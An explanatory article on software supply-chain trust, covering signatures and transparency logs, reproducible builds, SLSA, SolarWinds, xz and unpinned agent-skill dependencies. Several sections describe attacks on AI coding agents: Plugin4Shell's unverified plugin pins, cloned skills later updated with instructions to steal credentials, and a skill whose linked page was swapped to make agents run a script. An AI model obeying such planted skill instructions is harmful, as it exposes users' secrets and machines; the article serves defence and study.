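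The log is a *transparency log*, which means its operators can add entries but can't remove any without being detected. The digests of its entries form the bottom level of a tree. The operators hash each pair of neighbouring digests together to get the digest above, repeat this until a single digest remains at the top, and sign it. To prove that an entry is in the log, they supply the neighbouring digest at each level, and the user recomputes the top digest. For a log with a billion entries, that takes about 30 digests, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that a later version of the log contains all of an earlier one.

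With Sigstore, an attacker's target is the maintainer's account or release job instead of a key file, because taking over either is enough to produce a valid signature. Unlike the theft of a key file, this leaves a public record, but maintainers gain little unless they watch the log for releases they never made, and even then they find out only after the fact. An attacker who controlled the certificate authority could sign as anyone but would still leave entries in the log. To hide those entries, the attacker would also have to control the log and show different users different versions of it without any of them comparing what they saw.

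Sigstore doesn't prevent rollback, because a signature on version 1.2 is still valid after 1.4 comes out. Sigstore and TUF work well together, and Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys users need to check its certificates and log.

### Version tags that moved: tj-actions/changed-files

GitHub Actions runs a project's build and test steps on GitHub's machines. Projects can use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories. The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects. In March 2025, more than 23,000 repositories used it, and most referred to it by a version tag such as v45.

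On 14 March an attacker with a stolen access token moved most of the action's version tags to a single malicious commit. Projects that had specified different versions, some years old, now all ran the same new code. The code searched the build machine's memory for passwords and access tokens and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. GitHub took the action offline the next day, and the maintainers restored the tags.

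Git lets anyone with write access to a repository move its tags, so a tag like v45 does not pin a version, though many of these projects' owners probably thought it did. Red Hat (2026) describes a looser practice, in which a project refers to an action by branch name, so each build runs whatever is on the branch at the time. Projects that named the action by its full commit digest kept running the code they already had, unless they updated their pin to the malicious commit during those hours.

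The token theft probably began with another action, reviewdog/action-setup, where an attacker had moved a tag three days earlier. GitHub has since added a setting that lets administrators require actions to be pinned to full commit digests, and immutable releases, which let publishers lock a release's tag. Both are optional, so whether the delivered bytes are the reviewed bytes still depends on each project's choices.

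### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents such as Claude Code install plugins, which are bundles that can contain skills, from catalogues called marketplaces. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and pin it by recording that commit's digest. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a disclosure dated 17 September 2026, reports that four agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never verified that the files they ended up with came from it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore deliver other code to people who had pinned by commit, while the agent reported the approved revision.

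Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so malicious code could also reach an already installed plugin without any action from the user. That code would run with the same access as the employee using the agent.

The missing check is short. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line: after fetching the files, the agent determines which revision is actually in the folder and aborts unless it matches the pin. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses differed:

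| Agent | Response by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and won't fix it |

The Claude Code release notes don't mention the repair. The copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.179* lists nine changes, and the only one about plugins concerns how fast they load in remote sessions. The evidence that this version contains the repair therefore comes from AIR and the press coverage. The omission may have been deliberate, since vendors often don't disclose a security fix until the finder publishes.

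IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub defended Copilot by saying its own hosting service already blocks a step the attack needs. The researchers answered that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. Both points seem right. AIR concedes that a marketplace could blunt the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot by admitting plugins only from hosts that block this step, but that would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI. The agent itself should compare the delivered files with the reviewed ones, since only the agent has the files that are about to run.

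Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says lacks this kind of plugin pinning. Without pins, Antigravity can't have a fault in checking them, but its users need another way to keep a plugin at the version they reviewed.

AIR has an interest in the flaw seeming large, because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent plugins and says that customers of neither were affected. But it has working exploits against all four agents, and two vendors changed their products in response. Its description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem is harder to accept at face value. Package managers routinely compare a download with a recorded digest, and the flaw was the omission of that check. A program that installed ordinary libraries could have had the same flaw and the same fix.

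### Cloned skills on skills.sh

In a case from August 2026, the attackers had no pin to bypass. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that researchers at Zenity, an AI agent security company, found on skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel. The attackers copied existing skills and published them under lookalike names. At first the copies did nothing malicious. Once they had a good number of installs, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens from the user's machine and send them elsewhere.

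Anyone who reviewed one of these skills in its early weeks would have correctly found it harmless, and a user who pinned that version would have kept it. Pinning would not have helped users who arrived after the change, because they would have pinned the malicious version. They would have needed to review that version before installing it. The lookalike names are a separate problem, since a user can verify a skill's digest and still have chosen the wrong skill.

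One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but one person may have installed several of the skills, or the same skill on several machines, and some installs presumably came before the malicious change. Zenity could not determine how many people lost credentials. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone seemed to be reserving for later use.

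Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified. Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove copies that users have already installed, so each user has to delete them by hand.

Attackers can also take over a skill that people already trust. In earlier research cited by Help Net Security, AIR found that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own figures, but if they are even roughly right, a familiar maintainer's name is weak evidence of what a skill's next version will contain.

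### How far skills are pinned, signed or verified

The Agent Skills format has no field for a digest or a signature. An author can put a version number in the header's extra data, but agents aren't required to check it. Researchers have proposed signed manifests for skills, but for now any protection a skill has comes from the channel that delivers it.

The channels vary a good deal even within one product. In a Claude Code marketplace, each plugin's entry specifies where the agent should fetch it. The possible sources in Anthropic's documentation include a git repository on any host, a zip file downloaded over HTTPS, an npm package, and a folder that a command produces on the user's own machine. For a git repository, the entry can give a commit digest, and since version 2.1.179 the agent should fetch exactly that commit. An npm package at least has a version number that the publisher can't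 reuse. HTTPS encrypts the zip file in transit and authenticates the server, but the server's owner can later put a different file at the same address. If a command produces different files each time it runs, there are no fixed bytes to review.

Outside such marketplaces, a user who copies a folder from a repository, or creates a skill from the URL of a text file, gets whatever is there at that moment. The copy stays the same until someone or something changes it, which offers modest protection, but it may already differ from the version a colleague approved.

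A company can do better with ordinary tools by keeping approved skills in its own Git repository, having employees install them from a full commit digest, and comparing the files on each machine with that commit. It should compare them when the agent loads the skill, not only at installation, because the agent may have edited SKILL.md in between.

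## Whether the program was built from the reviewed source

If the user's copy of the formatter binary matches the digest from the build service, nobody has changed it since the build, but the service may not have built it from the 300 lines that the colleague read. A cautious user might download the source and compile it themselves. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why even that can fail.

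### Thompson's compiler

Thompson (1984), in his Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source, along with any amount of extra text. He then showed that a compiler can contain information that its source lacks. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose they want to add `\v`, a code for the vertical tab character, to the language. They first have to put the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source, because the existing compiler doesn't recognise `\v`. Once they have installed the result, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, and the new compiler will fill in the number. From then on, the number is in the compiler's binary but not in its source, and every later version inherits it.

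Malicious code can hide in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that it compiled the Unix login program to accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, he could delete both from the source. The corrupted compiler would still add them when compiling the clean compiler source, and the resulting compiler would still produce a corrupted login program from clean source.

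*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) reports that Thompson used the compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it, and that the compiler never left the company. The paper credits the idea to Karger and Schell, who had described it in a security evaluation of Multics, an older operating system.

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", which taken literally rules out nearly all software. Attackers have rarely needed a compiler backdoor that copies itself into later versions, as his did. In 2015 many Chinese app developers downloaded tampered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, and unknowingly published apps containing malicious code. The tampering didn't carry over into later versions of Xcode, so a fresh copy from Apple fixed the problem. Still, anyone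 who compiles source to check a binary is trusting a compiler, and Thompson showed that reading the compiler's source isn't enough to justify that trust.

### Checking one compiler with another

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a method, which Henry Spencer had sketched in a short posting in 1998, for checking a suspect compiler using a second one. Comparing the two compilers' outputs directly wouldn't help, because even honest compilers choose different machine instructions for the same source, so their outputs almost never match. The method works because programs with different bytes can do the same job. If two C compilers each translate a program that prints the sum 2+2, the two binaries differ, but both print 4. A compiler is a program whose output is a binary, so two differently compiled copies of one compiler should produce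 the same binary when they compile the same source.

Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. Write c(s, X) for the result of compiling s with X. In the simplest case, where A's makers compiled it with a copy of itself, the procedure is:

```
regeneration check:   c(s, A) = A ?
stage 1:              B1 = c(s, T)
stage 2:              B2 = c(s, B1)
final comparison:     B2 = A ?
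```

The regeneration check serves as a control. If A can't reproduce itself, something such as a timestamp varies between runs, and that alone would make the final comparison fail. A corrupted compiler can pass this check, as Thompson's would have. In stage 1, T compiles s into B1. B1's instructions differ from A's because T generated them, but if s is A's source, B1 behaves as A does. When B1 compiles s in stage 2, the output, B2, should therefore match A bit for bit. A never runs during the two stages, so it can't insert anything. If A contains Thompson's alterations, B2 will lack them and the comparison will fail.

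The method assumes that the machine, the program that compares the files and T have no hidden code that affects this job, though T may contain malicious code that affects other programs. T must interpret the language as s requires, including any non-standard features s uses. The compiler that s describes must always give the same output for the same input, and the tester must keep settings and libraries constant. Wheeler suggests choosing a T as unrelated to A as possible, such as an older compiler on a different kind of processor, because an attacker would then have had to corrupt both in the same way.

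Wheeler gives a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which compiles much of the world's Linux software, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate corruption. The trial on tcc, another small compiler, exposed an ordinary bug in how it converted 8-bit values. A match shows only that A corresponds to s for one release, and someone still has to read s. An attacker could put self-preserving code into the source of one version and delete it from the next, and a reviewer who skipped the version containing it would see nothing wrong.

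Diverse double-compiling still starts from a compiler that somebody else compiled. Bootstrappable builds avoid this by growing the tools from a program small enough for a person to check by hand. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, from the Linux distribution Guix, describes one such build, a graph of more than 22,000 packages that begins with a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 turns hexadecimal digits into bytes, and Guix counts its binary as source because it has an exact equivalent in commented text. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and after several more steps the chain reaches a C compiler. This reduces what the people who run it must take on trust, but they still rely on a kernel and a processor from elsewhere.

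### Rebuilding the program on another machine

An uncompromised compiler doesn't help if an attacker controls the machine it runs on. Reproducible builds address this problem. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), presented to Debian developers, defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit. A second party can then build the formatter on its own machine and compare digests. To get a backdoor past that comparison, an attacker has to insert the same code on both machines.

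Builds are seldom reproducible by default. Levsen's list of common causes emphasizes timestamps most, followed by build paths. Suppose the formatter's version message includes the time of compilation, and the compiler stores the folder name `/home/anna/formatter` to help with debugging. A rebuild on a server that night gives a different digest even though every instruction is the same. Packing tools can also add files in whatever order the disk lists them, and some compilers make choices that depend on random numbers. The usual fixes are to take the date from the last commit, replace the folder name with a fixed one and sort the files.

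Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind most of this work, runs a service that monitors the packages of Debian, a large Linux distribution, and tries to reproduce them. The process is simple in outline:

1. Debian's build machine records the packages in its build environment, with their versions, in a .buildinfo file.
2. The rebuilder recreates that environment from an archive of old packages.
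3. It builds the same source in isolation from the rest of the machine.
4. It compares the result bit for bit with the package that Debian distributes, and publishes the outcome.

Levsen reported these results in May 2026. Forky is the version in development and Trixie is the current stable release. The "any processor" packages contain no machine code specific to one kind of chip.

| Part of Debian | Packages reproduced | Source packages with failures |
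|---|---|---|
| Forky, 64-bit PCs | 97.2% | 512 |
| Forky, any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| Trixie, 64-bit PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| Trixie, any processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| Trixie security updates, 64-bit PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

The low rate for security updates comes from a small number of packages, but users install those packages in a hurry. Reproducible Builds also runs a harsher test that varies the build conditions to find fragile packages, and 95.4% of Forky's packages for 64-bit PCs pass it. The two figures measure different things, and the higher one is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the packages Debian ships match their source.

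Almost all of the failures are presumably innocent, so people expect a mismatch from a package that has never reproduced and wouldn't suspect a backdoor. Debian has therefore started to enforce reproducibility. Since May, its software has stopped new packages from entering the next release if they can't be reproduced, along with existing ones that used to reproduce and no longer do (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers added that there will be exceptions on request. Older packages that have never reproduced can stay for now.

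The rebuilders' results also need independent checking. Levsen asked his audience whether they wanted to put all their trust in him, and invited them to run their own rebuilders. Debian had five or six at the time, and a system for comparing their results through transparency logs was still future work. Debian users can already install a program that reports which packages on their computer failed to reproduce. In Levsen's example, it listed 60 of 2,268 packages.

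Reproducible builds do not detect the compiler attack Thompson described. The "same build environment" includes the same compiler binary, so if that compiler is corrupt, every rebuilder will produce the same corrupt formatter and report a match.

### Signed records: in-toto and SLSA

Rebuilding a program requires its source, which many companies keep private. Their customers can instead ask for a signed record of how the program was built, which means trusting whoever made the record.

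The framework in-toto, which Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, makes such records for each step. The project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the steps, the key of whoever may perform each one, and the way the files must pass from step to step. Whoever performs a step uses a tool that computes the digests of the files before and after, and signs the list. For the formatter, the records might contain the following (with invented digests):

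| Step | Files going in | Files coming out |
|---|---|---|
| Check out | none | format.c = a41e… |
| Compile | format.c = a41e… | format = 77c0… |
| Package | format = 77c0… | format-1.4.tar = e95b… |

The user's machine checks the signatures and confirms that each row starts with the digest the previous row ended with. If someone edits format.c between checkout and compilation, the compile row starts with a different digest and the check fails. The record shows that a41e… went into the compiler and 77c0… came out, but a corrupted compiler would have left the same kind of record. The layout can require two people to compile independently and get the same output, which adds a reproducible build to the chain.

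SLSA defines levels for such evidence. Version 1.2 of its specification, from November 2025, has separate tracks for builds and source, so a project can reach a higher level in one than in the other.

| Level | Requirement | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The project supplies provenance, a record of how it built the artifact | What the project says it did | Whether the record is true, since anyone could have forged it |
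| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | That the record came from the platform and nobody has edited it | Whether something in the build interfered with the record |
| Build 3 | The platform isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | That neither the project's build script nor another customer's build could easily forge the record | Whether the platform, compiler and dependencies were sound |
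| Source 1 | The project uses version control | Which revision is which | Whether anyone read it |
| Source 2 | The hosting system preserves the history and signs records of new revisions | How each revision got there | Whether the changes met any standard |
| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the project's stated rules | That the rules applied to every change | Whether the rules included review |
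| Source 4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change | That two people approved it | Whether they understood it |

The user has to compare the provenance with what they expected. Otherwise an attacker could copy the repository, add a backdoor, build it on a reputable platform and supply accurate Build Level 3 provenance for the wrong project. None of the levels requires a reproducible build, so even at the highest level of both tracks the user has to trust that the platform accurately reported what it did.

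### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, which companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. By early 2020 attackers, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had got into the company's build system. Their malware waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds signed the resulting updates as usual, and up to 18,000 customers received them. The security company FireEye, one of the victims, found the backdoor in December 2020.

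Reviewers of the repository would have found nothing, because the malicious file was never in it. The signature certified the backdoored update, and signed provenance at Build Level 2 would very likely have certified it too, recording that the platform had built Orion from the clean revision. Level 3 would have made the attack harder by requiring a fresh environment for each build, but it assumes that no attacker controls the platform, and here one did. In-toto's record would have matched the repository if the tool computed the digests before the malware swapped in the malicious file, and would have contained one wrong digest if it computed them just after. Since the malware could watch for the compiler, it could probably have watched for the recording tool too.

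An independent rebuild would have caught the attack if Orion's build had been reproducible. A separate machine building the approved revision would have produced a file without the backdoor, so its digest would have differed from the released file's. Because the source is proprietary, only SolarWinds or someone it invited could have done the rebuild. The company has since adopted parallel builds in separate environments to compare the results.

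### xz Utils

An attacker using the name Jia Tan contributed for more than two years to xz Utils, a set of compression tools in nearly every Linux system, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The release archives contained a build script that differed from anything in the public repository. During the build, the script extracted hidden code from what looked like binary test files, and on some systems that code could give an attacker access through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. By then the versions had reached development releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases most people run.

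An independent rebuild of Debian's xz package would have passed despite the backdoor. Debian builds xz from the release archive, and a rebuilder would have used the same archive and got the same malicious binary. Provenance from Debian's build machines would have correctly named the archive as the input. Signatures wouldn't have helped either. The file listing in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* shows that Debian's source packages for xz include the upstream project's signature on the archive, but Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases.

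Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the altered script, but legitimate archives also differ from their repositories. Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) explains that the differences are typically many generated files and copies of other projects' code. One altered script is easy to miss among hundreds of generated lines. The post considers two remedies. Distributions can stop building from archives that differ from the repository, or projects can publish instructions for deriving the archive from the repository, which outsiders then verify. The first remedy would have kept the script out of the build, and the second would have flagged it.

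Neither would have removed the test files, which were in the repository all along. The files would have done nothing without the script, but a reviewer had no practical way to tell what they contained, so two-person review at Source Level 4 might well have let them through. If the attacker had been forced to put the script in the repository too, reviewers would at least have had a chance to read it.

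Debian's checks on source have improved since then. Within weeks of Freund's discovery, a developer announced backseat-signed. According to a reply in *New supply-chain security tool*, the program can verify that a snapshot of a repository is the source Debian took in. The clean xz repository would have failed that test. Debian now also has a service called debaudit, which compares its source packages with the upstream projects or with git repositories. The meaning of a pass depends on what was compared. Debian's copy of the xz archive was identical to the one Jia Tan published, so a check of one against the other would have passed.

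Even that more modest check has gaps. *Re: Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026), a message to a Debian mailing list, says that nobody can prove that about 8% of the upstream archives in Debian's unstable branch are identical to the originals, and argues that this severely undermines reproducible builds. The point is fair, although "can't prove" includes cases such as an upstream website that no longer exists. A 97% reproduction rate covers only the step from Debian's source package to its binary. The colleague who read the repository on Monday also needs evidence that the source package was made from that repository.

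### Compiled files inside skills

Most skills have no build step, so a corrupt build machine can't affect them. The exception is a skill that brings compiled files with it, such as the Python caches that Liao and colleagues studied. The defence they propose, execution-aware validation, applies the idea of a reproducible build to each cache:

1. Starting from SKILL.md, it traces which scripts the agent could run, which modules those scripts import and which caches Python could load for them.
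2. For each cache, it compiles the matching source file with the same version of Python.
3. It discards filenames and line numbers from both results, and keeps the instructions, names and constants.
4. It accepts the cache only if what remains is identical.

A changed web address in one constant is enough to fail the comparison. Liao and colleagues tested this and four other checks on 100 skills with a substituted cache and 100 with a legitimate one:

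| Check | Substitutions caught, of 100 | Legitimate caches rejected, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any skill with a cache | 100 | 100 |
| Check that the cache's header is consistent with the source | 0 | 14 |
| Look for suspicious behaviour in the bytecode | 100 | 17 |
| Recompile and compare | 100 | 0, with no verdict on 14 |
| Full system | 100 | 14 |

The header check fails because the publisher writes both the header and the code. The 14 caches without a verdict came with no source to compile, and the full system rejects such caches. That seems right for a security check, but it also blocks publishers who have an honest reason for shipping a cache alone. Recompiling raised no false alarms for the 86 legitimate caches that did have source, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The comparison typically took around two milliseconds.

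The full system also looks for harmful instructions in text and images. It caught 464 of 500 malicious skills of five kinds (92.8% recall) and wrongly flagged 20 of 200 benign ones (10.0%). The best of the seven existing scanners reached 70.0% recall. The system caught all 100 cache substitution attacks, but its recall on the other four kinds was between 89% and 94%, and detecting those depends partly on a language model to interpret the files.

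If 1% of a registry's million skills were malicious, the system would flag about 9,300 of the 10,000 malicious skills and, with its false-positive rate of 10.0%, 99,000 of the benign ones. Roughly eleven out of every twelve warnings would be false. Its precision on the test set was much higher, at 95.9%, because that set had more malicious skills than benign ones.

Recompiling also has narrower limits. The cache tests used Python 3.11. When a skill loaded a cache through a custom mechanism and supplied no source, the comparison produced no result in any of 50 trials, and the system's map of the skill didn't show what would run. The method also assumes that the Python interpreter hasn't been compromised, which is the problem Thompson described. It reproduces only Python caches, so a skill that includes a compiled C program needs an ordinary reproducible build with the right source, compiler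 and settings.

In Python, substituted code is easier to remove than to detect. Liao and colleagues removed it from all 99 affected packages in that test by rebuilding the caches from the inspected source. A company that reviews skills could get much the same protection by deleting every cache before the review and letting Python make new ones. If a skill then stops working, it probably relied on code that nobody at the company had read.

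## Code and instructions that arrive after the review

Even if the user has exactly the formatter that the colleague approved, from an honest build and with a valid signature, it can still fetch and run code after the review that the colleague never saw. This breaks the closure condition that nothing outside the reviewed artifact may supply further code or instructions. Programmers often break it deliberately, because fetching code late brings in bug fixes, keeps downloads small and lets one package work on many kinds of machine.

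### Choices left until installation

A lockfile fixes which release each version range resolves to, but only for the project that contains it. npm leaves the author's ordinary lockfile out of published packages, so when a user installs the formatter as a standalone tool, npm chooses the version of every library again, even if the colleague reviewed the repository with its lockfile.

Some of those choices will probably differ from the colleague's. If a package has n unpinned dependencies, and each independently has a probability p of a new release between the review and the installation, the chance that at least one has changed is

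```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each of 30 dependencies has an independent 5% chance of changing after the review, the chance that at least one changes is about 79%. Nearly all of these changes are harmless, so people tolerate them.

In 2018, a volunteer who had taken over the popular npm package event-stream released a version with one new dependency, flatmap-stream, which was harmless at the time. About a month later, in October, a new release of flatmap-stream added code to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. The event-stream version had not changed, but it accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions that included the new release. A reviewer who had read that version of event-stream and all its dependencies in September would have found nothing wrong.

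An npm package can include install scripts, which are commands the package manager runs during installation, and some of these download more files. Puppeteer, a library for controlling a web browser, downloads a copy of Chrome this way because the browser is too large to put in the package. The user's lockfile contains the digest of the package but not of anything the script downloads. Its author can fix this by including the missing digests in the package. Electron, a framework for desktop programs, ships a list of digests with its npm package, and its install script checks the download against that list. Since January 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own client, has by default refused to run dependencies' install scripts until the user allows them.

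### polyfill.io

A website can fetch code even later, each time somebody opens a page. A polyfill is a piece of JavaScript that gives an old browser a feature that newer ones have built in. Site owners could use the polyfill.io service by adding one line to a page, and each visitor's browser then fetched a script that suited it.

In February 2024 the company Funnull acquired the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the service, urged sites to remove it immediately. In June the security company Sansec reported that the domain was sending some visitors on phones malicious code that redirected them to a betting site. Sansec estimated that more than 100,000 sites used the service. The domain's registrar suspended it within days, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, replaced links to it with links to a safe copy. The owners of the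 affected sites had not changed their own code, so a review in June would have found the same line that had looked harmless in January.

Browsers could already pin such scripts with Subresource Integrity. The page's author puts the expected digest beside the script's address, and the browser rejects any file that doesn't match. But polyfill.io sent different files to different browsers and updated them as browsers changed, so no single digest would match them all. A site could have kept its own fixed copy, but it would then have sent every visitor code that only the oldest browsers needed. Betts thought that by 2024 hardly any site needed the service.

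### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists what a program contains. CISA's *Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance that the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners updated in 2026, describes it as a nested inventory that should give each component's producer, name, version, licence and identifiers, and the other components it depends on. The 2026 edition adds a digest of the component's executable file, or a note that the digest is unknown. It also includes the "generation context", meaning whether the list was made before, during or after the build.

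An SBOM made during Monday's build of the formatter would list parse-lib 2.3.1 and its digest. If researchers find a security hole in that version next year, a company can search its SBOMs and learn within minutes which of its programs contain it. This is the main use of an SBOM. But if the formatter loads parse-lib from the user's machine, and that machine has 2.3.2 by Friday, the SBOM no longer describes what runs, even though it is still a correct record of Monday's build. Similarly, an SBOM from January 2024 could not have contained the digest of a script that polyfill.io first served that June.

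CISA's *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents* distinguishes six types of SBOM, a list of a program's components, by where the information comes from: the design, the source, the build, analysis of the finished artifact, the installed system or the running program. It warns that a build SBOM may give the wrong version of a library that the program loads dynamically. A runtime SBOM, which a tool makes by watching the program run, records dynamically loaded components and connections to outside services. However, a component appears only once the program uses it, so the list may take a long time to fill, and a reviewer can't have the complete list before approving the program.

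### Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code

Google took a stricter approach with Chrome extensions, the small programs that add features to the browser and can often read every page the user visits. Under Manifest V3, the current extension format, a developer has to put all the extension's code in the package submitted to the Chrome Web Store. This rules out what Google calls *remotely hosted code*, which is anything the browser executes from outside the extension's own files, such as a script from the developer's server. According to the store's policy, the rule exists so that reviewers can work out everything an extension does from the code they receive. Mozilla has a similar rule for Firefox, so both companies are in effect enforcing the closure condition.

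The rule covers code but not data. An extension may download images, synchronise a user's account, or fetch a configuration file that turns features on and off, provided that the logic for every feature is in the package. There are a few exceptions for code. Extensions that run scripts chosen by the user may do so through a special Chrome interface, which the user has to enable. Another exception covers the interface for debugging web pages. An extension may also display a remote page, with that page's own scripts, in a frame isolated from the extension's privileges.

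Data can still decide what reviewed code does. In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, into giving access to its store account, then published a malicious version of its extension, which passed the store's review. The code for stealing data was inside the package, as the rule requires, but it fetched a configuration from the attacker's server that specified which websites to target. Google's policy forbids developers to go further and build an interpreter into an extension to run complex commands from a remote server, even if the commands arrive as data.

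### An unpinned library in a skill

The formatter skill from SafeDep shows a late-resolved dependency in an agent skill. Its script is harmless, and a comment at the top lists the library it needs. With the names used here, the start of the script would look like this:

```
# /// script
# dependencies = ["parse-lib"]
# ///
import parse_lib
```

The comment follows PEP 723, a Python standard that lets a single file declare its dependencies. SKILL.md instructs the agent to run the script with uv, a tool for running Python programs. On each run, uv reads the comment, sets up a temporary environment, downloads the newest parse-lib from PyPI and runs the script. On Monday the colleague reads SKILL.md, the script and the current parse-lib, and correctly approves all three. On Thursday the library's owner publishes a malicious release. When a user asks for a tidy file on Friday, the new release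 runs with all the agent's permissions, and the skill still matches the digest from Monday.

SafeDep suggests that traditional attacks need the malicious code to exist when the user installs the package. That fairly describes a package that a user installs once and leaves alone. Event-stream's existing users, for example, were safe until they reinstalled. Here, uv chooses the release at each run, so the user doesn't have to install or update anything. SafeDep rightly adds that the underlying problem isn't new and affects any open-source package. It doesn't consider this a flaw in uv or in PEP 723, which recommends pinned versions but leaves them optional.

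Writing `parse-lib==2.3.1` in the comment would pin parse-lib to that version, but the libraries it depends on could still change. To control their versions too, uv can create a lockfile for a single script or ignore every release after a given date.

### A page that changed after the scan

According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR, the security firm that later disclosed Plugin4Shell, published a skill for a June 2026 test. The skill was advertised as a way to build a landing page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. It contained no suspicious code and no unpinned library, but its setup instructions sent the agent to documentation on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions for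 the agent to download and run a script, which only sent the user's email address to AIR.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that figure. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same number but attributes it to AIR. AIR was about to launch its marketplace, so it again had a commercial reason to want a large number. The Hacker News is equally sceptical of AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent, but considers the method sound because the scanners examine only the files they receive.

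Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the public evidence. The proposal to add the skill to a popular collection, its review and the file were all on GitHub, and the file was still there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its results. Hoppe found no malicious line in it. He argues that an honest author would also send an agent to the live documentation for a young product whose setup steps keep changing. The only thing wrong was the address, which looked plausible but didn't belong to Google. GitHub has no record of what AIR's page contained in June, so the evidence for the replacement comes mainly from AIR.

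A more careful reviewer could have looked up Google's real address and rejected the skill, but that check would not have helped if the link had pointed to a genuine site that an attacker later took over, as happened with polyfill.io. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

### Links among 1.43 million skills

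In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills depend on things outside their own folders. On 6 June 2026 they took a snapshot of SkillsMP, an index of public skill files on GitHub, and downloaded 1,434,046 of the 1,640,440 skills it listed. Their program searched each skill's header, instructions and code for dependencies on other skills, software packages and external services. It then followed the links to skills and packages, and recorded each result in an SBOM adapted to skills.

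| What the skill depends on directly | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| An external service | 319,013 | 22.25% |
| A software package | 221,925 | 15.48% |
| Another skill | 127,891 | 8.92% |
| At least one of these | 524,802 | 36.60% |

Only 1.40% of skills have a header field that could declare a dependency. The rest mention their dependencies in prose, commands or code, where ordinary SBOM tools mostly miss them. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the best of five such tools had an F1 score of 0.58 for finding packages, while a new program scored 0.93. F1 combines the share of a tool's findings that are correct with the share of real dependencies it finds. The older tools have no category for links to other skills or services.

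Someone who reads only the skill itself will miss much of what it depends on. Of the links to npm packages, 71.87% came through another skill, as did 73.33% of the links to PyPI packages. The npm package rimraf, a tool for deleting folders, was named by 1,495 skills, and another 5,160 reached it only through skills they reused. In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages, but those three skills led to 1,754 packages. By contrast, the median skill had half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones.

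Skill names are also unreliable. About 59% of skills share their name with at least one other, and nearly all shared names belong to skills with different contents. If a skill's instructions include using "the code-review skill", a reviewer and a user may well be thinking of different skills or have different ones installed.

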